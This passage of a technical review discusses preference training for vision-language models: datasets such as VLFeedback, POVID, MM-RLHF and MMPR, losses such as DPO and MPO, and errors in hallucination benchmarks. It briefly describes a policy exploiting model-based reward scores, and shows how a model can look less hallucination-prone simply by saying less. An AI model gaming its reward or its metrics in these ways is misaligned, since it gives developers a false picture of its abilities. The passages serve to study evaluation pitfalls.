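Training on all of VLFeedback raised the small model's LLaVA-Bench score to 90.6, above those of the 13-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA 1.6 without preference training (86.1 and 88.4). The small model probably remained less capable than the larger ones. Its MM-Vet score hadn't changed and was still ten points below the largest model's, and its POPE score had dropped to 81.8. Much of the LLaVA-Bench gain may come from style, since GPT-4 grades that test and GPT-4V wrote more than a third of VLFeedback's answers.

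Differences of two or three points may mean little. The MM-Vet score fell by another 2.6 points with the full RLHF-V dataset, which has only about 700 more pairs than the sample. Amirloo and colleagues also reported each method's best results after trying several learning rates and other settings, which makes small leads less reliable.

### The starting model, the prompts and the loss

Gains on an old model may not carry over to a better one. Zhou and colleagues, who built POVID, had found that all the preference datasets they tried improved LLaVA 1.5 on MM-Vet. None of the three datasets improved LLaVA 1.6, which started from a much higher score. Amirloo and colleagues suspect the datasets lack the specialised knowledge that the stronger model would need to improve.

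The prompts also affect which abilities change. In one reinforcement learning run, the reward model was trained on VLFeedback, but the policy was trained on POVID's images and prompts. The policy never trained on POVID's chosen or rejected answers, yet its POPE and MM-Vet scores were within a point of those from DPO on POVID. DPO on VLFeedback gave a POPE score about six points lower and an MM-Vet score about three points higher. A developer who wants to protect an ability should therefore include prompts that use it, whatever the preference labels reward.

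Some of the damage comes from the loss function. Training with DPO on all of POVID lowered MM-Vet from 43.9 to 40.6. A variant called IPO trains the model toward a limited gap between the chosen and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. With the same pairs, IPO left MM-Vet at 44.0 and raised LLaVA-Bench to 82.3. Its POPE score was only half a point lower than DPO's, but recall rose less, to 69.8 instead of 73.5.

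### Hallucinating less by saying less

A model can lower its hallucination rate without becoming more accurate. Suppose every claim in a description has the same probability $p$ of being false, independently of the others. A description with $n$ claims then contains at least one hallucination with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each claim independently has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being false, 40 per cent of ten-claim responses contain a hallucination, compared with 23 per cent of five-claim responses. A model that halves the length of its descriptions in this way almost halves the share of responses with a hallucination, although each claim is as likely to be false as before.

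The share of individual claims that are false would stay at 5 per cent, so reporting both rates reveals this simple case. But a model can lower both rates by leaving out its lowest-confidence claims. Suppose the photo of the cups and laptop has eight labelled objects. One description names six of them and invents a seventh object, so 14 per cent of its mentions are wrong. Another names only the cups, the laptop and the desk, all correctly. The second description looks better on every hallucination measure, but its recall is 38 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the first.

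In Amirloo and colleagues' comparison, training on RLHF-V lowered recall by about three points, so the model was describing less of each image. That drop seems too small to explain the whole gain on MMHal-Bench. But the model's POPE score also fell, so the results don't show that it got better at perceiving objects. Training on POVID raised both the POPE score and recall, which is stronger evidence of an improvement.

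When Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on VLFeedback, its score on MMHal-Bench rose from 2.89 to 3.02. Shorter answers can't explain the gain, because the average answer grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words.

Recall counts only labelled objects, so a model's descriptions can stop mentioning colours, positions and written text without changing the score. A model can also raise its recall by guessing at more objects, so recall means little without a hallucination rate.

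Word count doesn't distinguish between leaving out an unsupported guess, which helps the user, and leaving out a visible object such as a cup, which is a loss. In Xu's tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one question asked how many pages a book had, which the photo didn't show. The earlier version guessed, while the version trained with DPO answered that the number wasn't visible.

### Errors in the hallucination tests

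The tests also contain mistakes. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models scored between 86 and 88 on POPE even when other scores improved. They checked 100 answers marked wrong on POPE and found that the reference answer was incorrect or disputable in about 20. For example, the reference answer to "Is there a car in the image?" was "no", which is correct only if a truck doesn't count as a car. If a fifth of a model's apparent errors are not errors, a score of 87 should be nearly 90. A one-point gain in this range could reflect better perception or just closer agreement with debatable labels.

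The judge model in MMHal-Bench doesn't see the image, so it can mark a correct detail as a hallucination if the reference material doesn't mention it. Amirloo and colleagues compared two models' results by hand and disagreed with the judge in 21 of 96 cases. They therefore used GPT-4o as a judge, giving it the image along with the same questions and scoring instructions.

The choice of judge can change the conclusion. After LLaVA 1.6 was trained with BDHS, the method that hides most of the image to produce rejected answers, its MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.95 to 2.61 under the original text-only judge but hardly changed under the judge that is given the image. The text-only judge had probably misclassified some of the extra detail in the model's descriptions as hallucination. Training on all of VLFeedback left the text-only judge's score unchanged but raised the new judge's score by 0.24.

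The MMHal-Bench score also depends on how informative an answer is, so it can rise even if the model hallucinates just as often. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision 7B's score rose from 3.22 to 4.08 after training on MM-RLHF, but its hallucination rate on the same 96 questions stayed at 38.5 per cent. On another test, the share of its descriptions that contained an invented object fell only from 44.0 to 41.7 per cent.

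Amirloo and colleagues also found CHAIR and Object HalBench too noisy to rank their models well. Whether a model's score improves on either test depends partly on whether the test can detect the kind of hallucination the model has stopped making.

### The effect on general ability

VLFeedback compared its model with two others trained on data meant mainly to reduce hallucination. The table gives each model's scores before and after preference training. MME cognition is the reasoning half of MME, and MMMU, like MMMU-Pro, consists of exam questions about images.

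| Preference data | Starting model | MMHal-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA after fine-tuning | 1.76 → 2.05 | 1,316 → 1,203 | 260 → 273 | 33.1 → 30.6 |
| POVID | LLaVA 1.5 | 2.42 → 2.69 | 1,511 → 1,424 | 316 → 335 | 35.3 → 34.0 |
| VLFeedback | Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.89 → 3.02 | 1,439 → 1,540 | 363 → 397 | 35.9 → 37.4 |

All three reduced hallucination by this measure, but only VLFeedback also improved perception and exam scores. Li and colleagues credit the dataset's wider range of prompts and criteria. That is plausible, but the starting models also differ, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Despite the dataset's breadth, when Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6 on it, the model's POPE score fell by almost five points and its scores on two other tests of short answers about images fell by about two points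 each.

The two simple labelling rules that Li and colleagues used as controls both sharply lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's MME perception score. On MM-Vet, which accepts free-form answers, the score hardly changed under the rule of always preferring GPT-4V's answer (45.7 before, 45.9 after) and rose to 46.8 under the rule of always preferring the longest. Li and colleagues explain that the model had started to give detailed answers where MME requires a particular format. Some of the lost points therefore reflect a failure to follow instructions, which matters to users, rather than a failure to perceive the image. The drops after training on LLaVA-RLHF and POVID could have the same cause, which reading a sample of the wrong answers would confirm or rule out.

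Another control tests whether the model needed preferences at all. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat to imitate GPT-4V's answers from VLFeedback, without any rejected answers. It scored 1,583 on MME perception and 50.7 on MM-Vet, slightly better than the 1,540 and 49.9 from preference training. Preference training did better on reasoning. It raised the score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 40.0 to 42.5, while imitation lowered scores on both MathVista and MMMU. If a stronger model writes the chosen answers, researchers need this comparison before they can credit the improvement to preferences.

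### Gains across 27 benchmarks

MM-RLHF has the broadest published evaluation of the datasets covered so far. Zhang and colleagues asked whether preference training helps only with a limited set of tasks, and answered with "a resounding 'No.'" They tested three models on 27 benchmarks before and after training. These are some of the results for the largest, LLaVA-OneVision 7B:

| Area | Test | Before | After |
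|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | LLaVA-Bench | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Conversation | WildVision, win rate | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| General knowledge | MMStar | 61.8% | 62.6% |
| Documents | DocVQA | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| Reading text in images | OCRBench | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Reading text in images | TextVQA | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Mathematics | MathVerse | 16.4% | 18.5% |
| Video | Video-MME, without captions | 58.3% | 58.3% |
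| Several images | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 60.9% | 61.1% |
| High resolution | MME-RealWorld, English | 48.4% | 47.0% |

Conversation improved most. The paper reports that WildVision win rates rose by 50 per cent or more, but only the 7-billion-parameter model improved that much. The other two models' win rates rose from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent and from 41.8 to 49.0 per cent. GPT-4o judged these conversations and was also one of the models whose answers the annotators had ranked, so some of the improvement may come from writing more like GPT-4o.

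Most knowledge and perception scores moved by less than a point. The 7-point gain on OCRBench is an exception and looks most like a new ability, but scores on TextVQA and WebSRC, which also require reading text, rose by only 0.1 and 0.5 points. The researchers kept the vision encoder frozen, so the language model received the same information from it as before. The language model may have learned to use that information better, or to give its answers in a form that OCRBench accepts. Similar doubts apply to InternVL2-1B's 13-point gain on a Chinese version of MMBench, a general knowledge test, because the model gained nothing on SeedBench2-Plus.

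The 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on all three tests of high-resolution images, which are the closest thing in this evaluation to an unfamiliar kind of input. Zhang and colleagues think this is because their dataset contains few such images. They selected images for variety of content, without regard to resolution.

The paper places more emphasis on its multi-image results because the training data had no multi-image examples. All three models improved, but only by 0.3 to 1.3 points, and they could already answer some of these questions. The video results are similar. The 7-billion-parameter model's score for conversations about videos rose from 2.87 to 3.22 on one test, but its accuracy on Video-MME stayed the same.

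These results fit An and colleagues' claim that preference data does not mainly add new types of input that a model can process. Training on 120,000 varied pairs made the model much better at conversation and improved some of its reading and mathematics, all with types of input it could already process. The results also show that preference data affects more than tone and safety.

### Preference pairs for reasoning

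Preference data has expanded mainly into reasoning. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) started from an odd weakness in open models of the time. InternVL2-8B scored 58.3 on MathVista when answering directly but 56.8 when reasoning step by step.

One proposed cause of errors in long solutions is supervised fine-tuning. During that training, the model predicts each word of an example answer from the correct words before it. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes, and a long solution gives it more chances to make them than a one-word answer does.

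The MMPR dataset has about 3 million preference pairs. For about 2.5 million of them, the correct answer is known. InternVL2 models wrote several solutions to each question, each ending with a line stating the final answer. A solution that reached the correct answer could be used as the chosen one, and a solution that reached a wrong answer or none could be used as the rejected one. For example, if the question is how many cups are on the desk and the correct answer is 3, a solution ending in "3" would be preferred to one ending in "4".

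This works only where a program can compare answers reliably. The researchers left out general questions about photos and documents because the reference answers to these questions are often a single word or phrase. A correct answer written as a full sentence or a synonym could be labeled as rejected.

The other 750,000 pairs come from instructions without a clear correct answer. The chosen answer is the one the model gives when it can see the image. To produce the rejected answer, the researchers have the model complete the first half of the chosen answer without the image. After "Three cups stand beside", for example, the model has to guess what comes next. BDHS uses much the same idea.

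The method uses 571 tokens per pair, compared with 993 for RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks, and reduces hallucination by about as much. With the same prompts and chosen answers, InternVL2-8B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 18.4 to 7.6 per cent with the new rejected answers and to 7.3 per cent with RLAIF-V's. POVID's method gave 10.5 per cent.

For training, Wang and colleagues combined three losses in a method called mixed preference optimization (MPO):

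$$L_{\text{MPO}} = w_p L_{\text{DPO}} + w_q L_{\text{quality}} + w_g L_{\text{gen}}.$$

The weights $w$ set the importance of each part. With $\rho$ again standing for an answer's log-ratio, the two new parts are

$$L_{\text{quality}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)-\delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta-\beta\rho(y_l)\big), \qquad L_{\text{gen}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The quality loss applies to each answer separately, and $\delta$ is a running average of earlier rewards. The generation loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, divided by the answer's length.

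The quality loss subtracts a running average of the rewards, so it teaches the relative quality of an answer, not the absolute quality that Wang and colleagues describe. With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, which average −0.05. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give rewards of −0.1 and −0.6, which average −0.35. Subtracting the average leaves 0.25 and −0.25 in both cases. If all the pairs drift downwards together, the quality loss soon becomes insensitive to the change, like the DPO loss. Only the generation loss consistently opposes a fall in the probability of the chosen answers.

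In the experiments, DPO and its variants beat fine-tuning, but without the generation loss they gave a model little or no extra benefit from reasoning step by step. Large-scale training with DPO alone could also make answers repetitive. Adding the generation loss improved step-by-step reasoning with every variant. A version that updated the reference model every few steps, instead of keeping it frozen, reasoned much worse.

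The next table compares MPO with fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. The first number in each cell is for direct answers and the second for step-by-step reasoning. M3CoT tests multi-step reasoning in several subjects.

| InternVL2-8B | M3CoT | MathVista | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3 / 57.0 | 58.3 / 56.8 | 86.9 / 82.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 63.9 / 67.8 | 62.7 / 64.2 | 86.5 / 84.0 |
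| MPO | 77.2 / 79.2 | 64.5 / 67.0 | 87.0 / 88.1 |

After MPO, reasoning helped on all three tests. But on MathVista, fine-tuning on good examples alone provided 7.4 of the 10.2 points gained for step-by-step answers. The rejected answers contributed more on M3CoT and POPE.

Results on M3CoT overstate the method's benefit, because MMPR was built partly from M3CoT's training questions. On the other six reasoning tests, the gains were still large, averaging about 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7 for the 76-billion-parameter one. Neither model did worse on hallucination or general questions.

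Training on MMPR also affected performance on text-only tests, although every MMPR record includes an image. InternVL2-8B's average on 13 of these tests rose from 62.1 to 63.0. Its score rose from 15.6 to 20.8 on TheoremQA, which has difficult science problems, and from 52.3 to 56.4 on following instructions. Its score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 73.2 to 71.0.

A correct final answer does not guarantee a useful preference pair, as the rDPO experiments showed with a different model and loss. One way to address this is to score the intermediate steps too. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* gives VisualPRM as an example of a reward model that does this.

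### Preference data in models of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, developers of open models were using rewards from checkable answers on a large scale. They still used preference data, though often in a different form.

Training on fixed pairs can be a useful first stage before reinforcement learning because it takes little compute and gives the second stage a better model to start from. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes training with MPO, followed by reinforcement learning on fresh answers. The second stage improved on MPO alone at every model size tested, from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. The two stages together also beat reinforcement learning alone while using half the computing time. The comparison used reasoning and mathematics tests, so it doesn't show whether the first stage also helps with hallucination or conversation.

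Alibaba's training method in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) separates the two kinds of reward. The first phase of reinforcement learning covers mathematics, code, locating objects and visual puzzles, where rules or programs can check every answer. The developers sampled 16 answers to each multimodal prompt and discarded prompts for which all 16 were wrong. They also discarded prompts that the model being trained answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

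A second phase includes what the developers call preference alignment, which rewards helpful, factually accurate and stylistically appropriate answers to open-ended requests. An earlier Qwen model compares each new answer with a reference answer and scores it on several criteria. This AI feedback doesn't use a stored set of comparison pairs. The developers still use rule-based rewards wherever possible, because these are harder for the policy to exploit than a model's scores.

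That phase also uses tasks with checkable answers to correct errors left over from fine-tuning, such as miscounting objects in pictures that defy expectations or misreading clocks. In 2023, developers of preference data tried to correct such errors with human rankings and rewritten answers.

Preferences can also help select training data before reinforcement learning begins. Alibaba used reward models to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning, scoring answers for correctness, completeness, clarity, helpfulness and accurate use of the image. For the data that taught longer reasoning, it removed mathematics problems that a model could solve without the image. The final benchmark scores reflect the whole training process, so they can't show how much any of these steps contributed.

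Other developers combine rewards in similar ways. The same 2026 survey reports that Seed1.5-VL combined human feedback with automatic checks, and that MiMo-VL mixed several kinds of reward in one run of reinforcement learning. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with a dedicated reward system.

Preference pairs in their original form remain useful for specific faults, as the judges' verdicts on Xu's Llama 3 model showed. But Xu's scores for reading documents, answering questions about photos and general ability come from the model before DPO, so they don't show whether DPO made the model worse at any of these.
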